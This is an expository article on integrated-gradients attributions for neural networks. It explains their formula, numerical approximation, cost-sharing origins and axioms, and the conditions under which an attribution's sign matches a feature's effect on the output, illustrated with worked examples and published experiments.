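# The sign and stability of integrated-gradients attributions

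## What do integrated gradients compute, and what is their sign meant to say?

Integrated gradients explain one prediction of a differentiable model, usually a neural network. The method compares the input with a reference input, the baseline, and divides the difference between the model's two outputs among the input features. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the baseline is often a black image. Each pixel receives a signed number, its attribution, and an attribution map displays these numbers as a picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form.

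Explanations of this kind are called feature attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as the signed contribution of one feature to one prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the prediction alone does not determine these contributions, because a model with d features has d unknown contributions and only one known output, so infinitely many divisions fit. For a linear model, an obvious division is to multiply each feature's weight by the change in its value to get its share of the change in output. Integrated gradients extend this rule to models in which a feature's "weight" varies with the input.

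### Displacement times path-averaged gradient

The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the output under study, such as a classifier's probability for a class or its logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability). The input is x, the baseline is x′, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the displacement of feature i. The number α marks a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). With a black baseline, α = 0.5 is the input photograph at half brightness. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. Its integral over α is its mean along the line, called the path-averaged gradient.

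A feature's attribution is the difference between its value and its baseline value, multiplied by the path-averaged gradient. The attribution therefore has the same sign as the gradient when the feature is above its baseline, and the opposite sign when it is below. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however heavily the model relies on it.

Take F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0,0) and input (2,3). The straight line from baseline to input consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying by x₁'s displacement of 2 gives an attribution of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1, and multiplying by x₂'s displacement of 3 also gives 3. The two attributions add up to 6, which is F(2,3). The split would be equal for any other input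 too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that when F is a product of powers of the displacements, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. If F were x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, x₁ would receive 100/101 of the total.

The averaging matters because the derivative at the input can differ greatly from the derivatives along the rest of the path. In the example, using only the derivative at the input would credit each feature with 6, for a total of 12. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives a case from purchasing. A firm's spending is amount × price × exchange rate, and the three go from 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 12 and 1.5. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5, though spending rose by only 86. Integrated gradients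 divide the 86 into about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1.

Neural networks usually have the opposite problem, in that the derivative at the input is close to zero. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the preprint that introduced the method, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) brightened thirty photographs from black to their actual values while recording an image classifier's score for the top class. The score flattened out in every case, and for most images by α = 0.2. A gradient taken at the image's full brightness therefore misses most of the rise, which happened while the image was still dark.

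The formula needs the derivative to exist almost everywhere on the line. Networks normally meet this condition, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that max(x₁, x₂) fails it on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). The two features are equal along that whole line, so the function has a kink at every point and the attributions are undefined.

### What the sign inherits from completeness

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If g(α) is the output at point α on the line from x′ to x, then by the chain rule g′(α) is the sum over features of displacement times partial derivative at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

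The formula also implies linearity and the dummy property. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the attributions for the difference between two logits are the first logit's attributions minus the second's. The dummy property means that a feature the model ignores gets an attribution of zero, because the model's derivative with respect to it is zero everywhere.

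The sign's usual interpretation follows from completeness. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, a positive attribution means that the feature contributed to a rise in the output from baseline to input, and a negative attribution means that it contributed to a fall. They take the magnitude as the size of the contribution, in units of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues interpreted a chemistry network's attributions this way. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of the predicted score, and all other pairs together accounted for −3 percent.

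That reading needs some care, because completeness constrains only the total. For F = x₁·x₂, the split (10, −4) also adds up to 6. Linearity and the dummy property rule out some methods but still leave several. Every path method, which integrates the gradient along a chosen path from baseline to input, satisfies both properties, and so do averages over several paths. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with one such average, the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley-Shubik attributes one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

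As all features move together in tiny steps along the straight line from baseline to input, each step changes the output a little, and the derivatives split that change among the features. Feature i's attribution is the sum of its shares over all the steps. Saying that a feature with a positive attribution "contributed to a rise" means only that its shares add up to more than zero for this baseline and this straight line.

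### Approximating the integral

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and takes the mean:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

In the x₁·x₂ example, each feature then gets 3(m+1)/m with m steps instead of 3. One step gives 6 each, the same as using only the derivative at the input. Twenty steps give 3.15, 5 percent too high, and 300 steps give 3.01. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) states a standard bound on the error of the total, L‖x − x′‖²/(2m). Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance from baseline to input, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient along the line (the largest ratio of a change in the gradient to the change in the input). In the example L is 1 and the squared distance is 13, so the bound is 6.5/m and the true error is 6/m,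 but for a trained network nobody knows L beforehand.

The number of steps is therefore chosen from experience. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model they described as highly nonlinear. In more recent work on language models, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the remaining five. The placement of the points also affects the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error bound that grows with the slope of the integrand and the square of each step's length, and chooses the sample points to minimise it. An evenly spaced sum of twenty points puts only four in the first fifth of the line, where most of the 2016 photographs gained nearly all their score.

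Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the computed attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and adding steps if they do not. The check is useful, but *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum and F(x) − F(x′) equals the numerical error of the summed integral, so errors in single features can cancel and go undetected. For F = x₁² − x₂², going from (0,0) to (1,1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, which still add up to the correct total of 0.

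The total of the attributions seems to settle in fewer integration steps than the individual attributions do. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured the contributions of 16,384 routes through a network, rather than of pixels, on 1,012 images. The total was already within 1 percent at 8 steps, the fewest tested. The list of each image's largest contributions took longer to settle. By 64 steps, it shared over 90 percent of its entries with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images. For signs, this matters most near zero, because an attribution smaller than its integration error has an unreliable sign, and a correct total doesn't rule this out.

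### A rule for sharing costs

The formula is much older than its use on networks. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a theory of games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) applied it to telephone billing at Cornell University, which bought service in bulk and had to charge many small users fair rates that covered the whole cost. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), two pairs of researchers (Billera and Heath, and Mirman and Tauman) restated the theory in 1982 in purely economic terms, as axioms about cost functions.

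Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain the Aumann-Shapley pricing rule. Suppose a factory produces an order gradually, from nothing up to the full quantities, always in the same proportions. At every moment it charges each commodity its current marginal cost. The average charge per unit is the commodity's price. This price is the gradient averaged along the path from a baseline of zero, and the price times the quantity is the commodity's attribution. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the total cost of the order.

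When the rule was applied to costs, negative results were not expected, because producing more does not normally cost less. One of the axioms that Samet and colleagues list forbids negative prices when the cost function never decreases. Sun and Sundararajan adapted the rule to changes between any two points and dropped the assumption that the function never decreases, observing that negative attributions sometimes make sense even though negative cost shares do not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan then applied the rule to neural networks, whose outputs can rise or fall when a pixel gets brighter.

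### Four meanings of "positively affects the prediction"

Someone who objects that a feature "positively affects the prediction" and yet has a negative attribution may have any of four things in mind.

When a feature's partial derivative is never negative between baseline and input, raising the feature never lowers the output, whatever values the other features take in that range. Sun and Sundararajan's Conditional Nonnegativity axiom requires that the feature's attribution in this case be zero or have the same sign as its displacement (input minus baseline). Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because the average of non-negative derivatives is non-negative. A feature below its baseline value therefore correctly gets a negative or zero attribution. A related requirement, non-decreasing positivity, concerns outputs that never fall along any path on which no feature reverses direction.

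**The partial derivative is positive at the input.** This reading covers only tiny changes to the input image and ignores the rest of the line from the baseline. For F = 4x − x² with baseline 0 and input 3, the derivative at the input is −2, although the output rises by 3 from baseline to input.

**The removal effect is positive.** The output falls when the feature alone returns to its baseline value. If only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness makes the removal effect equal to the attribution. With several features the two can differ because, as Sundararajan and colleagues explain in the 2016 preprint, the effect of deleting a feature depends on whether it works jointly with others or substitutes for them. In x₁·x₂ both features are necessary, so each has a removal effect of 6, twice its attribution. In x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ at (1,1), either feature alone gives the full output,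 so removing one has no effect.

| Function, baseline and input | Derivative for x₁ never negative? | Derivative at the input | Removal effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂, (0,0) to (2,3) | yes | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, (0,0) to (1,1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4x₁ − x₁², 0 to 3 | no | −2 | 3 | 3 |

The same preprint shows how much gradients and removal can disagree on a real image. The classifier recognised a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938, but the pixels with the largest absolute gradients lay mostly to the left of and above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. Sundararajan and colleagues observe in the 2017 paper that removal tests also have a weakness, because an image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

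**A person sees that the pixel belongs to the object.** This is a judgement about the photograph, whereas the other three concern the function F. A network may well use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found that leaf pixels also stood out in the attributions for a picture of a cabbage butterfly. A network may also treat parts of the object differently. They applied the method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the edges of the lesions received positive attributions while the interiors received negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. That is plausible, but a doctor can't tell from the signs alone whether blacking out an interior would lower or raise the predicted grade.

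## When is a feature that raises the output guaranteed a non-negative attribution?

The sign of an attribution is known in advance when the output responds to the feature in only one direction. If the feature's displacement times its partial derivative is non-negative at every point on the line from baseline to input, then IGᵢ ≥ 0, because the attribution is the average of that product over the line. This holds no matter how much the other features raise or lower the output.

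For example, let F = x₁ + x₁·x₂ − 5x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The output falls from 0 to −3. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is positive along the line from the baseline to the input, so x₁ gets a positive attribution, 1.5. The other feature, x₂, gets −4.5.

The same argument limits the size of the attribution. The path-averaged gradient must lie between the smallest and the largest value that the partial derivative takes on the line, so

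min ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ IGᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ max ∂F/∂xᵢ

In the example, the derivative for x₁ ranges from 1 to 2 and the ratio is 1.5. If a pixel is 0.8 brighter than its baseline value and its derivative stays between 0.1 and 0.3, its attribution lies between 0.08 and 0.24. The bounds also hold for the finite sum that software computes, because the sum averages derivatives from the same line. When the derivative stays positive, using too few steps can therefore give an attribution the wrong size but not the wrong sign.

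The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, 4x − x² fails it between 0 and 3, but the attribution is still positive because the function rises more than it later falls.

### A model with one layer

In a model of the form F = H(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and H is an increasing function, every feature's derivative keeps one sign. Logistic regression is a model of this kind. The derivative for feature i is wᵢ × H′(w·x). As α goes from 0 to 1, the weighted sum moves at constant speed from w·x′ to w·x, so the average slope of H along the way is the total change in H divided by the distance covered. This gives a closed form, which Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use to analyse the stability of attributions:

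IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [H(w·x) − H(w·x′)] / [w·(x − x′)]

The fraction is the same for all features, and for an increasing H it is positive. The sign of each attribution is therefore the sign of weight times displacement. (If w·x equals w·x′, the slope H′(w·x′) takes the place of the fraction.)

A logistic unit with weights 2 and −1 outputs 0.5 at the baseline (0,0) and 0.731 at the input (1,1), where the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are 0.462 and −0.231. At (1,5) the output falls to 0.047, but x₁ still gets a positive attribution, 0.302. Each feature's removal effect has the same sign as its attribution, because setting feature i back to its baseline value lowers the weighted sum exactly when wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is positive.

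This link no longer holds with more layers. The derivative for a feature becomes a sum over all routes from that feature to the output, where each route contributes the product of its weights and activation slopes. This sum can change sign along the line from the baseline to the input.

### From the line to the whole box

A non-negative derivative along the straight line from baseline to input guarantees a non-negative attribution for integrated gradients, but not for methods that use other paths. For example, let F = 2x₁·x₂ − x₁²/2, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₂ − x₁, which equals α at the point (α, α) on the line, so integrated gradients give x₁ an attribution of 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ keeps x₂ at 0 while x₁ rises, so the derivative there is −x₁ and x₁ gets −0.5.

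The Conditional Nonnegativity axiom of Sun and Sundararajan requires the condition to hold over the whole box, meaning at every combination of feature values between baseline and input. Every monotone path method satisfies this axiom. On a monotone path, a feature only moves from its baseline value towards its input value, so each small step times the derivative has the sign of the displacement or is zero. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, proves that integrated gradients has the same property for models that are monotone by design.

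*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) introduced non-decreasing positivity, a requirement that concerns all features at once. A function is non-decreasing from baseline to input if its output never falls along any monotone path between the two, and non-decreasing positivity requires that such a function have no negative attributions. Since a monotone path may move one feature at a time, a function meets this condition only when displacement times derivative is non-negative for every feature throughout the box. For F = x₁ + x₁·x₂ − 5x₂, raising x₂ lowers the output, so non-decreasing positivity does not constrain the attributions, but Conditional Nonnegativity still requires a non-negative attribution for x₁.

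Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for functions with a continuous gradient, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The weights in the average may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the function. Every monotone path method satisfies Conditional Nonnegativity, so any method that meets these four axioms does too.

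The axioms are easy to check for averages of monotone path methods. The proof of the converse turns the problem into one about cost sharing, for which Eric Friedman published a similar theorem in 2004. It first shifts and reflects the features so that the baseline becomes zero and every displacement is positive. A continuous gradient on a closed box is bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function to F gives a function that never decreases. Friedman's theorem covers that function, because non-decreasing positivity makes all its attributions non-negative. The proof then uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions.

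The trick works for F = −x₁·x₂ on the unit square, for example. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which never decreases in either feature there, and integrated gradients give each feature 0.5 at (1,1). The added function contributes 1 to each feature's attribution, so subtracting that contribution leaves −0.5 each, which adds up to the correct total of −1.

Many networks have kinks, for example because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the theorem to such networks, provided the attributions exist and almost every path in the average has only a negligible part of its length on the kinks.

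### Why the 2017 uniqueness claim failed

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. They gave no proof of their own but cited Friedman's theorem, reasoning that dividing a cost is the same mathematical problem as dividing an output with the baseline fixed at zero.

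Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman made two assumptions that do not hold for networks. In his setting, a cost never falls when somebody demands more, and every cost share is non-negative by definition. A network's output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, in which case completeness requires at least one attribution to be negative. A theory for networks must therefore allow negative attributions, and doing so also allows methods that Friedman's definitions excluded, such as those that integrate along a path that doubles back.

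Their counterexample uses F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,0). On the unit square this function never decreases in either feature. The path goes from (0,0) up to (0,1), across to (1,1) and back down to (1,0):

- While x₂ rises from 0 to 1, x₁ is 0 and the output stays at 0.
- While x₁ rises from 0 to 1, x₂ is 1 and the output rises by 1, which goes to x₁.
- While x₂ falls back to 0, x₁ is 1 and the output falls by 1, which goes to x₂.

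The attributions are 1 and −1, and they satisfy all four of the 2017 axioms. But x₂ gets −1 even though raising it never lowers the output and it ends at its baseline value. Integrated gradients assigns 0 to both features.

Longer detours can make the attributions arbitrarily large in magnitude. For the input (1,1), Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that circles the unit square clockwise n times and then goes straight to the input. This path attributes 0.5 + n to x₁ and 0.5 − n to x₂, so ten circuits produce 10.5 and −9.5.

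Two later uniqueness claims had the same flaw. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) relied on affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Lundstrom and colleagues found a looping path that also satisfies this axiom. For x₁·x₂², from (0,0) to (1,1), this path attributes −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂, while integrated gradients attribute 1/3 and 2/3.

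Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argued in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance reduces every attribution problem to the difference between two cost-sharing problems. This fails even for a model with a single feature. A method that gives the feature F(x′) − F(x), the change in output with its sign reversed, satisfies both axioms but assigns the feature a negative share of a cost that it raises.

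All three claims hold for functions with a continuous gradient once non-decreasing positivity is added. This addition does not single out integrated gradients, since the Shapley-Shubik method is also an average of monotone path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, among methods that use one monotone path, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies affine scale invariance and gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features with equal values. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the 2017 axioms alone single out averages over all paths, including those that double back.

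Such paths also occur in practice, when researchers attribute an output to neurons inside the network. Conductance, a common measure, tracks each neuron's value as the input moves along the straight line, and that value may rise and then fall. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons whose values are 4x(1 − x) and x, and the input x goes from 0 to 1. Raising either neuron's value never lowers the output on this range, but their conductances are −2/3 and 2/3. The sign guarantee for pixels doesn't carry over to hidden neurons.

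### An attribution can shrink while its feature grows

An attribution that is non-negative at every input doesn't necessarily grow with the feature. For example, let F = min(x₁,1)·x₂, with baseline (0,0) and x₂ = 1. F never decreases in x₁, but raising x₁ beyond 1 leaves F unchanged and shrinks the attribution to x₁, which is 1/(2x₁) in that range.

At (1,1), the derivative for x₁ equals α along the line, so its average and the attribution are both 0.5. At (2,1), the line is (2α, α), and x₁ reaches the cap halfway. The derivative is α until then and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.125. Multiplying by the displacement of 2 gives an attribution of 0.25. The output is 1 in both cases, but x₁'s attribution has halved and x₂'s has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. At (10,1), x₁'s attribution is only 0.05.

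The attribution can even shrink while the output rises. Chen takes the function x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂) from the cost-sharing literature. With x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but x₁'s attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. This happens because a larger x₁ changes the direction of the whole line from the baseline to the input, so x₁ covers most of its range while x₂ is still small, where the output soon stops responding to x₁.

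Integrated gradients lack demand monotonicity, which requires that if a function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature alone never reduces its attribution. This property is stronger than the sign guarantee. Every monotone path method gives a feature zero attribution at its baseline value, so under demand monotonicity, raising the feature from there cannot make its attribution negative.

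In *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1999) studied cost-sharing rules that are additive (linear for unweighted sums) and satisfy the dummy axiom. They showed that such rules are random order rules if they also satisfy demand monotonicity and scale invariance (independence from units of measurement). Random order rules switch the features from baseline to input one at a time and average each feature's effect over the possible orders, using fixed weights. Shapley-Shubik, which Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley when they apply it to models, weights every order equally.

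Demand monotonicity combined with a cap on the shares for interchangeable goods also leads to serial cost sharing. In serial cost sharing, all demands grow from zero at the same speed, and each stops at its final value.

The Aumann-Shapley rule, and therefore integrated gradients, follows from scale invariance and average cost pricing. Average cost pricing means that everyone pays the same price per unit when the cost depends only on the total quantity. For F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (3,1), integrated gradients give 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion to the quantities, whereas baseline Shapley gives 0.5 each. Friedman and Moulin prove that no additive rule with the dummy property can satisfy both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity.

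| Rule | How the features move from baseline to input | Demand monotone? | x₁'s attribution for min(x₁,1)·x₂ at (1,1), (2,1) and (10,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | all together, in proportion to their displacements | no | 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Baseline Shapley | one at a time, averaged over all orders | yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Serial cost sharing | all at the same speed, each stopping at its input value | yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

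For some functions the choice makes no difference to demand monotonicity. With a baseline of zero, the rate at which x₁'s attribution grows with x₁ is

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x₁ + α·x₁·∂²F/∂x₁²) dα

with both derivatives taken at the point αx. If F never decreases in x₁, this can be negative only where the second derivative is negative, that is, where the output is flattening out. Sun and Sundararajan note that path methods with scale invariance are all demand monotone when marginal costs increase. The scores of image classifiers tend to flatten out, as the thirty brightened photographs from 2016 showed, so demand monotonicity may well fail for them.

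Chen uses comparisons between features to argue that the failure may not always matter. Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default as min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), where x₁ counts payments more than two months late and x₂ counts payments between one and two months late. Increasing x₁ by one always adds at least as much risk as increasing x₂ by one. For an applicant with ten payments more than two months late and one between one and two months late, baseline Shapley attributes 0.025 to each of the ten and 0.05 to the other, so the less late payment appears to be worse. Integrated gradients attribute about 0.029 to each of the ten and 0.014 to the other. Chen recommends baseline Shapley when the model need only be monotone in single features, and integrated gradients when some features must always count for more than others.

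He also suggests using an earlier record as the baseline to find the effect of a recent change. For x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with baseline (1,1) and input (3,1), only x₁ differs from the baseline, so it gets the whole 0.25 rise in output.

### Do trained networks meet the condition?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many pixels meet the sign condition in trained image networks, but attribution maps offer some indirect evidence. With a black baseline, no pixel has a negative displacement, so a negative attribution means the output falls somewhere on the line as that pixel gets brighter. This happens in the retina network, which has negative attributions inside the lesions. However, the map doesn't show whether a given pixel's derivative keeps one sign along the line or changes sign, since either can produce the same attribution.

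Software that computes integrated gradients can, with little extra computation, record each pixel's smallest and largest derivative as well as the mean. A user can then check whether the derivative changed sign across the sampled points and estimate the bounds on the attribution.

Positive derivatives at the sample points don't prove that the derivative is positive along the whole path, because it might change sign between two of them. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, a derivative can change by at most L‖x − x′‖/m from one of m evenly spaced points to the next, so a smallest sampled derivative above that amount would rule out a change of sign. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so in general no such L exists. Checking the whole box is harder still, because a box with n features has 2ⁿ corners.

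Designers can instead build the condition into the model. If a network has only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, the chain rule implies that its output never decreases when an input increases. Designers can also impose this requirement on chosen features only. The guarantee then holds for the constrained features at every input and every baseline, without any need to inspect gradients.

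Monotone models suit credit scoring because one more overdue payment should never lower the predicted risk of default. Chen cites earlier work in which models with monotonicity constraints generalised better and were easier to interpret. The signs of attributions matter here because, as he notes, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give detailed reasons for refusing credit even when they use machine learning. If the model is monotone and the baseline has no overdue payments, integrated gradients can't attribute a reduction in predicted risk to late payments.

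For images, there is no natural reason to expect the output to always rise or always fall as a pixel gets brighter. If a classifier's logit for "cat" never decreased when any pixel got brighter, a blank white image would score at least as high as any photograph of a cat.

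## How can a feature that raises the prediction receive a negative attribution?

A pixel can have a positive gradient at the input and a positive removal effect and still receive a negative attribution, because the derivative may be negative on most of the line from baseline to input. The sign of the attribution also reverses when the pixel's input value is below its baseline value.

### Interaction between features

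Let F = −x₁ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input. The derivative with respect to x₁ is −1 + 1.5x₂, which is +0.5 at the input. Setting x₁ back to 0 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so the removal effect is also +0.5.

On the line from baseline to input, x₂ equals α, so the derivative for x₁ is −1 + 1.5α. This is negative until α reaches 2/3, and its average is −0.25. Since x₁ changes by 1 along the line, its attribution is −0.25. The derivative for x₂ is 1.5α, which averages 0.75, so x₂ gets an attribution of 0.75. The two attributions add up to 0.5, as completeness requires.

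The attribution to x₁ is negative because increasing x₁ lowers the output when x₂ is small and raises it only when x₂ is large. A bright pixel might affect a classifier this way if it counts against "cat" on its own but in favour when a second bright pixel completes the edge of an ear.

Baseline Shapley gives the same attribution, so the straight path does not cause the negative sign. Switching x₁ on first changes the output by −1, and switching it on after x₂ changes the output by +0.5, so the average is −0.25. The two methods agree on every function that is a sum of products in which no feature appears twice, because both divide each product equally among its features. If no product contains more than two features, the attribution is also the mean of the change in output from adding the feature alone to the baseline and the drop in output from removing it alone from the input.

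| Feature | Added alone to the baseline | Removal effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The removal effects add up to 2, four times the actual rise in output, because each feature's effect includes the full 1.5 that the product contributes. Integrated gradients assign x₁ only half of that, 0.75, which is less than the 1 that x₁ subtracts on its own, so its attribution is negative. In general, for −a·x₁ + b·x₁·x₂ with positive a and b, the removal effect is positive and the attribution negative whenever b lies between a and 2a.

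The disagreement can be larger when more features act together. For −0.2x₁ + x₁·x₂·…·x₁₀, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the removal effect of x₁ is 0.8. Its attribution is −0.1, because it gets −0.2 from the first term and only a tenth of the product. The derivative with respect to x₁ is negative on the first 84 percent of the line. Image classifiers presumably combine far more than ten pixels, so a pixel that is necessary for the prediction could easily have a small negative attribution.

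A feature can have a positive gradient at the input and a negative attribution even when it doesn't interact with other features. The function x² − 2x falls from 0 to −0.75 as x goes from 0 to 1.5, but its derivative at 1.5 is +1. Because x is the only feature, its removal effect is also negative.

### Logits and probabilities

Whether a pixel raises the prediction also depends on which output the user chooses to explain. Suppose a two-class classifier has one input, x, and its logits are 2x and 3x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the logit of the first class rises by 2, so x gets an attribution of 2. The probability of that class is 1/(1 + eˣ), which falls from 0.5 to 0.269 because the logit of the second class rises by more. If the user explains the probability instead, x gets an attribution of about −0.23.

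With any number of classes, the derivative of the probability pₜ of class t is

∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ × (∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₛ pₛ ∂zₛ/∂xᵢ)

where zₛ is the logit of class s. The sum is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel therefore lowers the probability of "cat" wherever it raises the "cat" logit by less than this average.

The sign of a logit's attribution can also change while the classifier's probabilities stay the same, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. In the example, subtracting 2.5x from both logits gives −0.5x and 0.5x, which changes the first logit's attribution from 2 to −0.5. The difference between the two logits avoids this problem, because its attribution is −1 in both versions.

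An experiment on trained networks shows the same distinction between outputs. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study on nine image classifiers. They moved each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the target logit's gradient raised that logit, but when they subtracted the other logits' gradients, weighted by probability, the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy rose instead. This weighted difference has the same sign as the gradient of the probability. The experiment used gradients at the input, but integrated gradients average the same kind of gradient, so their signs also depend on which output is chosen.

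### Flat outputs and noisy gradients

When the output flattens out early on the line, as it did for the thirty brightened photographs from 2016, the flat part adds little to the total of the attributions but can change individual ones a great deal. Suppose the output is constant from α = 0.3 to α = 1, and two pixels with a displacement of 1 have derivatives of 5 and −5 there. Their effects cancel at every point, so the output doesn't change, but over this stretch the first pixel's attribution rises by 3.5 and the second's falls by 3.5.

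Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they split the line at the point where the target logit had made 90 percent of its total change and computed the attributions from each part separately. On average, this point came at α = 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19.

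The flat part accounts for only 10 percent of the change in output, yet the absolute values of its attributions added up to 2.5 times those from the steep part for Inception-v3 and 1.8 times for the other two networks. This implies a large amount of negative attribution. For example, suppose the output rises by 1 for an image with a ratio of 2.54, the average for Inception-v3. The attributions from the steep part add up to 0.9, so their absolute values total at least 0.9. The absolute values from the flat part must then total at least 2.28, although the attributions themselves add up to only 0.1. The negative attributions from the flat part must therefore total at least 1.09 in magnitude, more than the whole rise in output.

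The two parts also produced different maps, with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.47 (1 means the maps differ only in scale, and 0 means they are unrelated). The complete map was more similar to the flat part's map (0.85 to 0.88) than to the steep part's (0.63 to 0.80).

Miglani and colleagues then tested which part gives the better pixel ranking. They removed pixels in steps of 10 percent, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a more informative ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 with the steep part, 0.16 with the flat part and 0.25 with the complete map. The order was the same for the other two networks. The flat part therefore seems to carry some information about the model, but less than its weight in the map suggests.

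In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov and colleagues explained why these contributions don't average out. The change in output along the line depends only on the component of the gradient that points along it. In their example image, the full gradient was more than ten times as large as this component, and the full gradient stayed large from α = 0.3 onwards while the output hardly changed. They found that gradients at different points were correlated, so the same irrelevant pixels kept accumulating attribution. If the rest of the gradient had pointed in a new random direction at each step, its contributions would mostly have cancelled.

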